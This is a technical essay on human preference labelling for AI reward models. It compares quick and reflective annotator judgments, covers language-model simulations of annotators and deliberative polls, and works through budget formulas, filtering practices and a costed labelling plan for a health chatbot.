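GPT-5-Mini's predictions differed from people's real answers by an average of 0.01 points because its errors almost cancelled out, but its prediction for a typical individual was off by 0.82 points. The models also predicted the neutral option too often. They predicted that people would change their views more often than participants actually did, but by smaller amounts. They also failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. These errors matter for preference labels because a model that predicts a small shift for everyone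 gives little help in finding the few annotators who would switch.

A rule that predicts everyone will repeat their first answer is harder to beat than it looks, because its average error is only the average size of people's changes. In the DeliberationBench experiment, Hewitt and colleagues found that talking to a chatbot moved people's ratings on a 0-to-10 scale by an average of 0.94 points on questions from the Dallas poll and 1.30 points on questions from Meta's forums. The rule would have been off by the same amounts on average.

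### Digital twins

Knowing more about each person might improve predictions. A *digital twin* is a language model given a long record of one person's earlier answers and used to predict how that person would answer new questions. The best-known public dataset for building digital twins is *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which covers over 2,000 Americans and 500 questions. Its last survey wave repeated some questions to measure how consistently people answer.

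Early results were encouraging. The twins in that dataset were about 72 percent accurate on questions the model hadn't seen, or 88 percent as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes another project that built twins of 1,052 people from two-hour interviews. On a long-running American social survey, these twins reached 83 percent of people's own consistency, compared with 74 percent for models given only demographics.

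A larger test was less favourable. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited people from the public dataset to take part in 19 new studies and compared their answers with their twins' answers on 164 outcomes:

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
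| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Those facts and all the earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy here is one minus the average error as a fraction of the scale's range, so even random answers score 0.63. The correlation is more informative because it measures how well the twins predict which people will give higher answers than others. It is weak, at 0.20, even though each person spent about 145 minutes giving the earlier answers.

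The twins weren't much better at predicting averages. Their average answer differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from asking about ten people. If a developer wants only the average answer to one question, asking a few dozen people would usually be more accurate than simulating 2,000.

None of these studies asked twins to predict what their human counterparts would think after reflection. Ordinary survey answers record immediate judgments, so a twin that reproduced them perfectly would give the developer more labels based on immediate judgment.

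### Predicting average effects

Models do better when they only have to predict which way a group's answers will shift. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, a 2026 study led by Ashwini Ashokkumar, covers 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate the answers of representative Americans who saw different versions of each experiment, then compared the answers between versions to predict the effects. These predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memory alone doesn't explain the result. In an earlier working paper, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues put the correlation at 0.85. The correlation was lower in a second set of 15 very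 large studies, though still similar to that of expert forecasters.

Other work suggests that contested moral questions are harder to predict. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, reported 78 percent accuracy in predicting the results of 276 experiments in real-world settings, but found that experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas could be much more difficult. The assisted-dying example is closer to those experiments than to most consumer questions.

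GPT-4 also consistently overestimated the size of effects. Doubling every predicted effect would leave the correlation unchanged, but it could reverse a preference label. Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer A, and a fact sheet would lower this to 52 percent. A model that predicts twice the effect would put A at 44 percent, so it would wrongly predict that most annotators prefer B, even though it got the direction of the change right.

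Choosing a simulator by how closely its answers resemble real ones can fail, because a model can predict individual answers fairly well and still misjudge how an intervention changes them. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three small, older models simulate 59,508 people in 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on 11 ways of changing climate attitudes and behaviour. The models' errors on individual answers were only 7 percent larger than those of simple regressions, but their errors on the effects of the interventions were about twice as large, at around 9 percentage points compared with 4.4.

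An effect is the difference between two groups' answers, so a model can get the general level of the answers right and still get the difference wrong. When the researchers chose the prompt that gave the most realistic individual answers, the error on effects rose in eight of nine comparisons. They chose it using only data from people who had received no intervention, much as a developer with only immediate labels would.

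### A real deliberative poll, simulated

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce a complete deliberative process. They used the 2017 poll on whether South Korea should resume or halt construction of the Shin-Kori 5 and 6 nuclear reactors. The poll's organisers had released the records of the first survey.

For each of six language models, the researchers created 498 simulated participants from these records, matching the real panel's initial opinions, sex and age. Each simulated participant received one respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion. It chose a side, read short summaries of both cases and chose again. It then joined a group of six for three rounds of discussion, with a private choice after each round. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction, among those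 who chose a side:

| | At the start | After information | After discussion | After sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

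The six simulated panels started with between 29 and 89 percent in favour. After discussion, all six had a majority for halting construction, while the real panel favoured resuming it.

The last column shows a control called a *sealed monologue*, in which the simulated participants again spoke three times but saw only their own earlier turns. It serves the same purpose as a re-ask control with people. The results with and without other speakers differed by at most nine points, whereas a larger difference would be expected if hearing others had caused the changes. Neither set of results matched the real panel for any model.

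Jang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated debates about eight questions on the environment and low birth rates. Across the six models, 41 to 50 percent of simulated participants changed sides in a debate, and 39 to 44 percent did so in a monologue. On most questions, groups ended with nearly the same views whether all their members had started on one side, all on the other, or half on each. The simulated participants seem to have moved towards the model's default position.

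This was not apparent from the transcripts. Other language models rated the debates as respectful and increasingly responsive, but they rated the monologues at least as highly on respect and quality of reasons. A developer who finds a simulated discussion thoughtful therefore has little evidence that it changed anything.

Another test varied only the source of an argument. When GPT-6-sol's simulated participants read an argument against their position, 93 percent switched if the prompt presented it as their own previous turn, 75 percent if the prompt gave no source, 34 percent if it attributed the argument to an expert, and 18 percent if it attributed the argument to another participant. Arguments from other participants had the least effect, even though a deliberative poll is meant to get participants to listen to each other.

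All six models gave the correct outcome when the researchers asked about the poll directly, so they didn't fail for lack of knowledge about it. Replacing the reactors' name with a fictional one didn't bring any model more than two points closer to the real panel.

The simulation included much less than the real event, which ended with a three-day session with experts and moderators. The wording of the summaries may also have made the models favour halting construction. The summary of the case for halting ends with the verdict that the long-term risk outweighs the money already spent, while the other summary ends with a fact about emissions. But the wording can't explain why five of the six models were already significantly wrong before reading either summary.

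The real panel also changed more than the table shows, because the percentages exclude undecided people, who fell from 35.8 percent of the panel at the start to 3.3 percent at the end. With them included, support for resuming construction rose from about 37 to 57 percent, and support for halting it rose from about 28 to 40 percent. The balance between the sides hardly changed because the undecided people split in roughly the same proportion as everyone else.

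A developer who used no model and assumed that balance would stay at 57.0 percent would have missed the final result by 2.2 points, while the six simulations missed it by 10 to 29 points.

### Simulated groups agree too much

In other studies, simulated groups reached agreement more often than the human groups they copied. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) replayed 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle, giving each simulated member a real participant's first answer. The simulated groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human ones, but more consensus didn't mean more correct answers. About a fifth of the human participants never posted a message, whereas the simulated members almost always posted.

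*DEBATE* (2025) reports a similar result for opinions. In 20 groups of four people, discussion reduced disagreement in private opinions by 0.11, while a simulation with a small Llama model reduced it by 0.33.

Models may converge because they drift towards the same default, as in the Korean study, or because they shift towards the views of whoever they are talking to. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people debated chatbots that took the opposite side. The gap between them shrank by about half, mostly because the chatbots shifted their positions, while people's opinions barely changed.

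In the assisted-dying example, a simulation with this fault would suggest that discussion resolves most of the disagreement about whether a chatbot should state a view. The developer might then train on a consensus that no real group would reach.

### Replacing the annotator with a model that reasons

A developer could also have a model judge the outputs directly instead of predicting people's judgments. A *reasoning reward model* writes an analysis of two outputs before scoring them, so it can at least appear to do what a careful annotator does.

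The case for using language models to predict reflective judgments is strongest on questions with right answers. A model can judge every pair in a dataset for a small fraction of the cost of human annotators, including pairs on subjects for which the developer has no expert. It can also be more accurate than people, as the AI system was in the Google DeepMind study of factual claims. If the annotators' purpose is to provide evidence about a fact, as in the blood-pressure example, a model that reliably chooses B serves that purpose too.

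Asking a model to think again differs from giving it something new to consider. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) compared how people and models revise their answers. Both answered a question, then saw an earlier answer, either their own or someone else's, and decided whether to change it. In one task, they read a film review and guessed the reviewer's rating from 1 to 10. In another, they identified the reasoning behind an answer to a maths problem.

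| | Squared error on film ratings | Accuracy on maths reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 2.43 → 2.00 | 83.0% → 88.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 → 2.06 | 82.9% → 81.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 → 2.02 | 80.1% → 78.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.01 → 2.24 | 77.6% → 77.5% |
| Mistral Large | 1.76 → 1.86 | 75.0% → 74.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 → 1.94 | 94.8% → 95.3% |

People improved on both tasks when they revised their answers. All five models got worse at the film ratings, and revising made little difference to their maths. In the maths task, each model's second explanations moved closer to what it typically wrote when it answered afresh. The newer GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 also lost 0.4 and 1.1 points in maths.

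Part of the harm came from the instructions, which asked the revising model to agree or disagree with the earlier answer. When the researchers told models to change an answer only if they found a specific error, the models revised much less and the harm shrank, though it didn't disappear.

The comparison is also somewhat biased in people's favor. They started with much larger errors on the film ratings, so they had more room to improve, and even their revised ratings were less accurate than Claude's first ones. In some cases they had seen another person's rating before giving their second answer, and averaging two noisy guesses reduces error without any reflection. The researchers checked the models' revisions against fresh answers but describe no such control for people.

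These results show that a second look without new information adds little to a model's judgment and can make it worse. They don't show that people judge better than models. Reasoning before the first answer seems to help more. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, had by far the best first answers of the five models on the maths task. A developer would probably gain more from a model that reasons once, with access to reliable sources, than from one that keeps reviewing its own judgment.

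The objections are more serious when annotators are meant to represent the public. One is that models' answers vary less than people's. Jang and colleagues gave simulated Koreans the original survey questions on the environment, which asked for a first and second choice from eight or nine options. Two real respondents of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same two options 4 to 8 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 47 percent for two simulated respondents. The simulations also often got the direction of differences between groups wrong. On two-option versions of the questions, GPT-6-sol matched the direction of the real difference in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51.

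A model may also be biased. In the assisted-dying example, it may prefer the reserved answer only because its developer trained it to avoid taking sides. Its labels would then reflect the developer's earlier choice while appearing to reflect the public's. And where annotators have authority in Coyne's sense, even a perfect forecast couldn't replace their decision, just as an accurate opinion poll can't replace an election.

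A high score on an ordinary preference benchmark wouldn't answer these objections, because the benchmark's labels may be immediate judgments. A better test of a reasoning reward model would have experts follow a stated process to judge the same pairs as the model, then judge some of them again weeks later. Suppose pharmacists repeat their own considered labels 92 percent of the time. A model that agrees with them 90 percent of the time could stand in for them on similar questions, but one that agrees only 78 percent of the time could not, even if it writes long analyses.

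Collecting arguments is a safer way for a developer to use simulated discussion. Over three rounds, GPT-6-sol's simulated participants nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave, and most gave reasons for both sides. People on each side could check a list of these reasons for arguments they had left out of a briefing. This use doesn't require assuming that the simulated participants represent anyone, though Jang and colleagues didn't test whether the list covers what real people would raise.

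### A validation protocol

Before using predicted labels, a developer should test the model on real data that records each person's first answer and their answer after the chosen reflection process. To collect this data, the developer could run the process with a few hundred annotators on a few hundred pairs of outputs, include a control in which annotators are asked again without the process, and set part of the data aside for testing.

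The test data should contain people and outputs that don't appear in the data used to build or tune the predictor. Otherwise, the model could do well by copying how other annotators answered the same question. The test data should also stay private until the test is over, so the model can't have learned the results in training.

The model then has to beat simple rules. Take the invented critique trial from earlier, in which 60 percent of annotators first chose A. After the critique, 20 percent of the whole group switched from A to B and 6 percent switched from B to A. If a prediction is the probability that someone ends up choosing A, the simple rules get these squared errors:

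| Rule | What it predicts | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Everyone keeps their first answer | 0.26 |
| Chance changes only | People switch as often as in the re-ask control | 0.21 |
| Same shift for everyone | One in three people who chose A switch, and 15 percent of those who chose B | 0.18 |

The last rule needs only two numbers, which a developer can estimate from a small pilot, and uses no information about who the annotators are or what the outputs contain. A model that scores 0.20 does better than predicting "no change" but worse than this rule. A model that reliably scores below 0.18 on new data has learned something about which people switch, or on which pairs. For ratings on a scale, the equivalent rule adds the average shift to everyone's first rating.

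Group predictions need the same two comparisons, one in which each pair's share stays the same and one in which it moves by the average shift on other pairs. The strength of this test depends on the number of questions, not the number of people. A single poll such as Shin-Kori can show that a simulation is bad, but a good result on one question could easily be luck.

The developer should also check that the model is using the material annotators read. It could replace the critique with an irrelevant text, or with a critique of the other answer, and see whether the predictions change. Li and Ji ran a similar test by rewriting climate messages to argue the opposite. The predicted effects on beliefs and policy support generally followed the change, but the predicted effects on behaviour didn't.

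The developer should report results separately for each type of question, because a model may pass on medical pairs and fail on contested laws. For questions about public opinion, the developer should also compare the spread of predicted answers with the real spread, in case the model predicts the majority's answer correctly but leaves out minority views.

Some public data would be enough for a first trial. Pohl and colleagues have released their participants' answers, and the repository *Predicting Slow Judgments* contains the 2018 data. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) describes a benchmark built on twelve topics from citizens' assemblies, with surveys from before and after deliberation. But these datasets record opinions and factual judgments, not choices between AI outputs, and newer models may have seen them in training. A trial on them can identify poor candidates, but a model that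 passes still needs a test on the developer's own pairs of outputs.

If the model passes, the developer can use its predictions for pairs that no annotator will reconsider, mark those labels as predicted, and keep sending a random sample to people. That sample can show when the model stops predicting accurately. Developers can also use a small human sample to correct the predictions, as *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) discusses. If the model fails, the developer can still train on the test data, which are real reflective judgments.

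## Dividing a budget between more labels and more careful ones

A developer with 10,000 minutes of annotators' time could collect 10,000 one-minute judgments or 1,000 ten-minute ones. The quick labels give a more precise average, but of people's immediate judgments. If the developer wants to know what people think after reading a fact sheet, collecting more quick labels won't remove the difference between people's immediate judgments and their judgments after reading it.

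### When slow labels win

Suppose that 50 percent of people prefer A at first and 40 percent prefer it after a stated process. The developer wants the second figure, $p_s$, but quick labels estimate the first, $p_q$. If $\bar{x}$ is the average of $n_q$ quick labels, its error is

$$\bar{x} - p_s = (\bar{x} - p_q) + (p_q - p_s)$$

The first part is chance, which averages out to zero. The second is the systematic gap $b$, here 0.1, which stays the same however many people answer. Squaring and averaging gives the expected squared error for quick labels, and slow labels have no gap to add:

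$$E_{\text{quick}} = b^2 + \frac{p_q(1-p_q)}{n_q} \qquad E_{\text{slow}} = \frac{p_s(1-p_s)}{n_s}$$

If a quick label takes one minute and a slow one takes ten, a budget of $B$ minutes gives mean squared errors of $0.01 + 0.25/B$ for quick labels and $2.4/B$ for slow ones. These are equal when $B = 2.15/0.01 = 215$ minutes. With a smaller budget, quick labels are more accurate, because the developer can collect so few slow labels that chance adds more error than the gap between quick and slow judgments. With a larger budget, slow labels are more accurate. At 10,000 minutes, the quick average is typically off by 10 percentage points and the slow one by about 1.5.

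The crossover depends heavily on the gap. If reflection lowers support only from 50 to 47 percent, the crossover is at about 2,500 minutes, and if reflection doesn't change average support, quick labels are always better. The developer doesn't know the gap in advance, and measuring it takes a lot of labeling time. A pilot in which 100 people answer both ways takes 1,100 minutes, and if reflection changes 20 percent of answers, it still leaves a margin of error of about nine points on the gap.

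### Combining the two

The developer can also use slow labels to correct the quick average. Some people give only a quick answer. A separate random group answers both ways, at 11 minutes each, and the average difference between their two answers becomes the correction:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(S_j - Q_j)$$

Here $Q$ is 1 if a person's quick answer is A and 0 if it is B, $S$ records the slow answer in the same way, $n$ people answer quickly only, and $m$ answer both ways. On average, the first term equals $p_q$ and the second equals $p_s - p_q$, so the sum has no systematic gap. (This assumes that giving a quick answer first doesn't affect the slow one.) The squared error is then

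$$E_{\text{mixed}} = \frac{p_q(1-p_q)}{n} + \frac{g - b^2}{m}$$

where $g$ is the gross change, the share of people whose two answers differ. With 10,000 minutes, the developer could buy 2,300 quick-only labels and 700 pairs of answers:

| | 20% of answers change (15% leave A, 5% join it) | 5% change (4% leave A, 1% join it) |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective support for A | 40% | 47% |
| Squared error, 10,000 quick labels | 0.0100 | 0.00093 |
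| Squared error, 1,000 slow labels | 0.00024 | 0.00025 |
| Squared error, mixed design | 0.00038 | 0.00018 |

Combining quick and slow labels works well when few answers change on reflection, because the quick answers then contain most of the information and the correction is precise. When many people switch in both directions, the correction is noisy and the developer does better buying only slow labels. At these costs, even the best mix beats slow labels alone only if fewer than about 11 percent of answers change.

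The developer can reduce the damage by multiplying every $Q$ in the formula by a weight between 0 and 1. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any weight fixed in advance. The developer can use a pilot to choose the weight. In the first column of the table, a weight of 0.46 lowers the mixed design's error to 0.00024, the same as with slow labels alone. In the second, a weight of 0.69 lowers it to 0.00013.

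### Predictions in place of quick labels

The same formula works if a language model supplies the cheap answers. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) averages a model's predictions over a large unlabelled set, then subtracts the model's average error on a small labelled set. Survey statisticians have long known this as the difference estimator.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people would prefer a new chatbot's answers to the old one's after reading a fact sheet. A model predicts 46 percent across 50,000 pairs. On 1,000 random pairs that people have judged after reading the sheet, the model's predictions average 45 percent and people's answers 39 percent. The corrected estimate is 40 percent. The 95 percent interval is roughly

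$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{errors}}}{1{,}000} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{predictions}}}{50{,}000}}$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is a variance. If the errors have half the variance of the answers, the margin falls from 3.0 points to 2.1.

The interval is valid even if the model is badly biased, provided that the labelled pairs are a random sample of the whole set and the model hasn't trained on their labels. The model's accuracy affects only how much money the developer saves. According to a rule of thumb in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the fraction by which the number of labels needed falls is about the square of the correlation between predictions and answers. A correlation of 0.7 would roughly halve the number, while the 0.2 correlation of the digital twins described earlier would reduce it by about 4 percent. Very poor predictions can make the interval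 wider than it would be without them, which is why *PPI++* (2023) introduced an automatically chosen weight for the predictions.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how often to pay for the expensive answer when every case already has a cheap one. In the notation used here, with costs $c_q$ and $c_s$, the best share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{c_q}{c_s}\cdot\frac{g}{p_s(1-p_s)-g}}$$

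When 5 percent of answers change, this gives a design in which everyone answers quickly and a random 16 percent go on to answer slowly. The 10,000 minutes allow about 3,870 quick answers and 610 slow ones, with a squared error of 0.00013. This improves on the unweighted mixed design because the quick answers from people who answered both ways now also count towards the quick average.

All these formulas are for estimating an average, such as support for A or the new chatbot's win rate. A reward model has to score thousands of different outputs, and knowing that a fact sheet lowers support for a type of answer by ten points doesn't show which individual labels are wrong. The formulas also leave out the variety of prompts, which matters for a reward model. But reward models have the same basic problem, since adding more quick labels only makes them better at predicting people's immediate preferences.

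### Asking several people the same question

Many developers spend extra money on having several people label each pair. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, studied when this beats labelling new items. If each of $2N+1$ people independently gives the right answer with probability $p$, their majority is right with probability

$$q = \sum_{i=0}^{N}\binom{2N+1}{i}p^{2N+1-i}(1-p)^i$$

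The sum adds up the chances of every result in which the wrong answers are a minority:

| Chance that one person is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |

The last row shows the blood-pressure example, where 40 percent of annotators first choose the sound answer. Asking more annotators the same quick question makes the majority *less* likely to be right, because repeated labelling reinforces mistakes that most annotators share, even though it removes scattered ones.

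When people are right more often than not, the choice between relabelling old items and labelling new ones depends on how much the model still has to learn from new items. Sheng and colleagues took 12 datasets with known answers and flipped some labels at random. In one dataset, when labels were 60 percent accurate and the model already had 100 examples, relabelling those examples improved it more than adding new ones. Adding new examples was better when labels were 80 percent accurate and the model had only 50.

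Sheng and colleagues also tested which items should get the extra labels. Spreading the labels evenly gave an average accuracy of 73.7 percent, while giving them to items where both the existing labels and the trained model were uncertain gave 79.5 percent. A simpler rule, relabelling the items with the most mixed labels, eventually did worse than spreading them evenly, because it kept returning to the same few items and never revisited those whose labels all agreed on the wrong answer. The errors were random by design, so the experiments can't show what happens when annotators share a misconception. The paper lists correlated errors as a topic for future work.

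Later work doesn't settle on one number of labels per item. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested 15 fixed budgets on datasets of emotion labels, and spreading the budget across items beat concentrating it on fewer items every time. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated comparisons between two models and found that the better choice depended on the measure. Having more items was better when counting which model came closer to human ratings on each item, while having more people per item was better when measuring the average distance from those ratings. For preference data, this suggests spreading quick labels widely when training a reward model on clear-cut pairs, and asking many people about fewer pairs when the goal is to measure how opinion splits.

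### Which disagreements does a filter remove?

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset from NVIDIA, is a good example of current practice. Lambert counts the HelpSteer datasets as the largest recent human preference data released for language models. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, three to five people judged each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Annotators wrote one or two sentences of justification and could search the web but not use language models.

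The researchers removed every pair for which anyone had said neither response was valid. For the rest, they kept the three ratings that agreed most and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points. They averaged the three ratings and rounded the result. The final dataset has 40,476 pairs from over 6,400 annotators, and reward models trained on it scored about ten points higher than earlier ones on two benchmarks.

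The researchers drop large disagreements because these suggest that the task was too subjective or that annotators missed something important. If annotators missed a warning, they should take a second, slower look, but ratings of −3, −2, +2 and +3 in the assisted-dying example may reflect a real difference in values. The filter removes both kinds of pair before anyone can tell which disagreements came from oversights and which from values.

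With five annotators, the filter always keeps the pair, even if all five people choose at random, because at least three ratings must be on the same side and any three on one side are within two points of each other. However, it usually discards the minority's ratings. Suppose that in the blood-pressure example, three people who like A's tone give −2, −2 and −1, while two who know about high blood pressure give +2 and +3. The filter discards the two informed ratings and records that A is better.

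So the procedure discards some of the pairs that most need reflection, and it can make others look settled. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that filtering is one cause of the dataset's high agreement (a weighted kappa of 0.89).

Leaving every disputed pair in the training data isn't obviously better. In simulations for *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025), reward models trained on noisier comparisons led to worse choices, which supports filtering out disputed pairs. But a developer can also use the disagreement in training. Kaufmann and colleagues trained a reward model to put wider gaps between outputs when more of the four annotators had agreed. It scored 3.0 points higher on a benchmark than a standard reward model, and needed about 30 percent fewer pairs to match it. For a developer who wants reflective labels, the natural choice is to hold disputed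 pairs back from training and send a sample of them for slow labelling.

### Aiming slow labels

The best rate of slow labelling differs between types of question. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* shows that the rate should rise with the square root of the expected squared difference between the quick and slow answers, up to 100 percent. If slow labelling changes 36 percent of answers on medical pairs and 4 percent on pairs about tone, medical pairs should get slow labels three times as often. When estimating an average, the developer has to weight each slow correction by one divided by its chance of selection, or the medical pairs would count too much.

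The researchers tested this by estimating how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in a public set of comparisons. Their method reached a typical error of five points with about 40 percent of the usual budget. The expensive judge was a larger language model, though, and most of the saving came from mixing cheap and expensive judgments at a fixed rate. Choosing which cases got the expensive judgments added much to the saving only when the data was restricted to cases where the cheap model was most or least certain. On the other datasets, the cheap model's uncertainty was a poor guide to where it was wrong.

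A labelling interface can record signs of hesitation at almost no cost. Response time is the most obvious sign, but it also depends on the annotator's reading speed and the length of the text. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore ranked times only within the same annotator and among texts of similar length. In simulations, using these rankings matched the standard method's performance with 61 to 83 percent of the data. On real comparisons, as described earlier, the timings didn't help. Using annotators' own statements about whether a preference was slight or clear raised the benchmark score by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

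Reading traces show more of what the annotator did, but the measured differences are also small. de Langis and colleagues found that annotators switched back and forth between the two answers in about 18 percent of trials, and did so more often when they disagreed with others. Pairs of annotators who disagreed spent 338 milliseconds on each word, compared with 315 for pairs who agreed. That 7 percent gap is far too small to use for sorting individual labels. The annotators also had to uncover blurred text with a mouse, which isn't how people normally read.

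Neither study asked anyone to judge the same pair again after a reflective process, so neither shows that hesitation predicts a change of mind. The most useful trace may simply be which parts of an answer the annotator uncovered. If an annotator never uncovered the last paragraph, and that paragraph contains a warning, the developer has a specific reason to ask again. De Langis and colleagues suggest adding comprehension questions about the later parts of answers.

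Developers can also use models to look for divisive pairs before anyone labels them. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) found that disagreement is moderately predictable from the item alone, but that models often underestimate it on items where people take opposite sides. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several ways of choosing the most informative comparisons of simulated movements, and none beat random choice with real crowdworkers' labels. Developers should therefore always choose some of the pairs for slow labeling at random. This also lets them check whether judgments of the targeted pairs change more with reflection.

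### Fewer good labels or many ordinary ones?

Liu and colleagues come close to testing this choice. When they added 12 million unchecked pairs to their starting data, the reward model hardly improved, but it improved steadily when they added checked pairs. This is good evidence against just buying more pairs, although the two sets didn't cost the same. Language models did most of the checking, and the people who checked pairs spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each, so the result supports curation more than reflection.

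*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. More effort per comparison is often worthwhile when human labels are scarce, and more comparisons are better when labels are cheap. The extra effort here is picking the best of several outputs, which improves the comparison without giving annotators more to think about. The following plan includes a direct test, which would spend the same amount on quick labels and on reflective ones, train a reward model on each set, and score both models on considered judgments left out of both sets.

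### A plan for 3,000 pairs

Suppose a developer is training a health chatbot and has 3,000 pairs of answers. In 1,900 pairs, the answers differ in their medical advice, as in the blood-pressure example. In 1,000, they give the same advice in different tones. In the other 100, one answer states a view on a contested question such as assisted dying and the other doesn't. The contested pairs cover five topics, with 20 pairs on each.

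All annotators start with quick labels. The developer then chooses 150 medical pairs at random and gives them the full set of comparisons, which provides a rough estimate of how often answers change on each medical topic. The developer uses these estimates to choose another 450 medical pairs, favouring topics with many changes, split votes and unread endings. Every pair keeps at least a 5 percent chance of selection, so that pairs with unanimous quick labels can also be rechecked. All 100 contested pairs get slow labels. Tone pairs get them only in a small check of whether people's reactions are stable.

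A quick judgment takes two minutes. A second judgment takes six minutes, in which the annotator reads a short sheet, answers a comprehension question, rereads both answers, writes one sentence in favour of the answer they are inclined to reject, and chooses again. Annotators in the re-ask control group also spend six minutes, but they read a sheet on an unrelated subject and do not write the sentence.

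| Arm | Pairs | People per pair | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answers, medical and tone | 2,900 | 3 | 2 | 17,400 |
| Quick answers, contested | 100 | 20 | 2 | 4,000 |
| Second answer after a fact sheet, medical | 600 | 3 | 6 | 10,800 |
| Re-ask control, medical (both answers) | 150 | 3 | 8 | 3,600 |
| Fact sheet before any answer, medical | 150 | 3 | 8 | 3,600 |
| Second answer after a balanced briefing, contested | 100 | 10 | 6 | 6,000 |
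| Re-ask control, contested | 100 | 10 | 6 | 6,000 |
| Quick answer repeated some days later, tone | 100 | 3 | 2 | 600 |
| Training and planted checks | | | | 8,000 |
| **Total** | | | | **60,000** |

The developer assigns people to the arms at random, and draws those who label the contested pairs from a random sample of the public. With 450 second answers in each of the first two medical comparison groups, the margin of error on the net shift caused by the sheets is about six points. The margin will be somewhat wider in practice because each person labels many pairs. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for this can raise the number of raters needed, in one dataset from 40 per item to 100.

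Pharmacists write a fact sheet for each of 30 medical topics. Each sheet takes 90 minutes, including a second pharmacist's check. Two pharmacists also label each of the 150 random medical pairs. For each contested topic, two independent teams write a balanced briefing. This comes to about 100 hours of expert time.

The annotators cost $24,000 at $24 an hour, and the experts cost another $9,000 at $90 an hour. The total of $33,000 works out to $11 per pair, compared with the 10 to 70 cents that Liu and colleagues report. The rate per minute is the same in all arms, and nobody earns more for changing an answer or agreeing with the majority.

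A small bonus can depend on planted questions with known answers, such as a contradiction between two paragraphs. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes the problem that such questions address by adding a commitment level $\theta$ to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\theta\,(r_A - r_B)\big)$$

A fully committed annotator has $\theta = 1$ and chooses an output with a one-point lead 73 percent of the time. This falls to 62 percent at $\theta = 0.5$, and at $\theta = 0$ the annotator is guessing. Pay can raise $\theta$, but it can't give annotators medical knowledge they lack.

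According to Lambert, vendors typically deliver preference data in weekly batches over about six weeks, and buyers use the first weeks to settle the instructions. The 150 random pairs belong in those first weeks. Labels lose value as the chatbot changes, because developers want comparisons of the current model's outputs, but the developer can reuse the fact sheets and briefings on the next version.

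**Fields to store.** Each judgment gets its own row, and a second answer never overwrites the first.

| Part of the record | Fields |
|---|---|
| Pair | Prompt, both outputs, model versions, topic and type |
| Person | Anonymous code, how recruited, relevant expertise, pay |
| Question | Exact wording, order of the outputs, role the annotator was asked to take |
| Process | Arm, text and version of any sheet, order of arguments, time since the first answer |
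| Answer | Choice, strength, reason, response time, parts of the text left unread |
| Selection | Why the pair got slow labels, and its chance of being chosen |
| Use | Which label went into training, its weight, and the rule that decided |

**Which label to train on.** The developer writes these rules down before seeing any second answers:

| Pairs | Label used for training |
|---|---|
| 150 random medical pairs | None; they are kept for testing |
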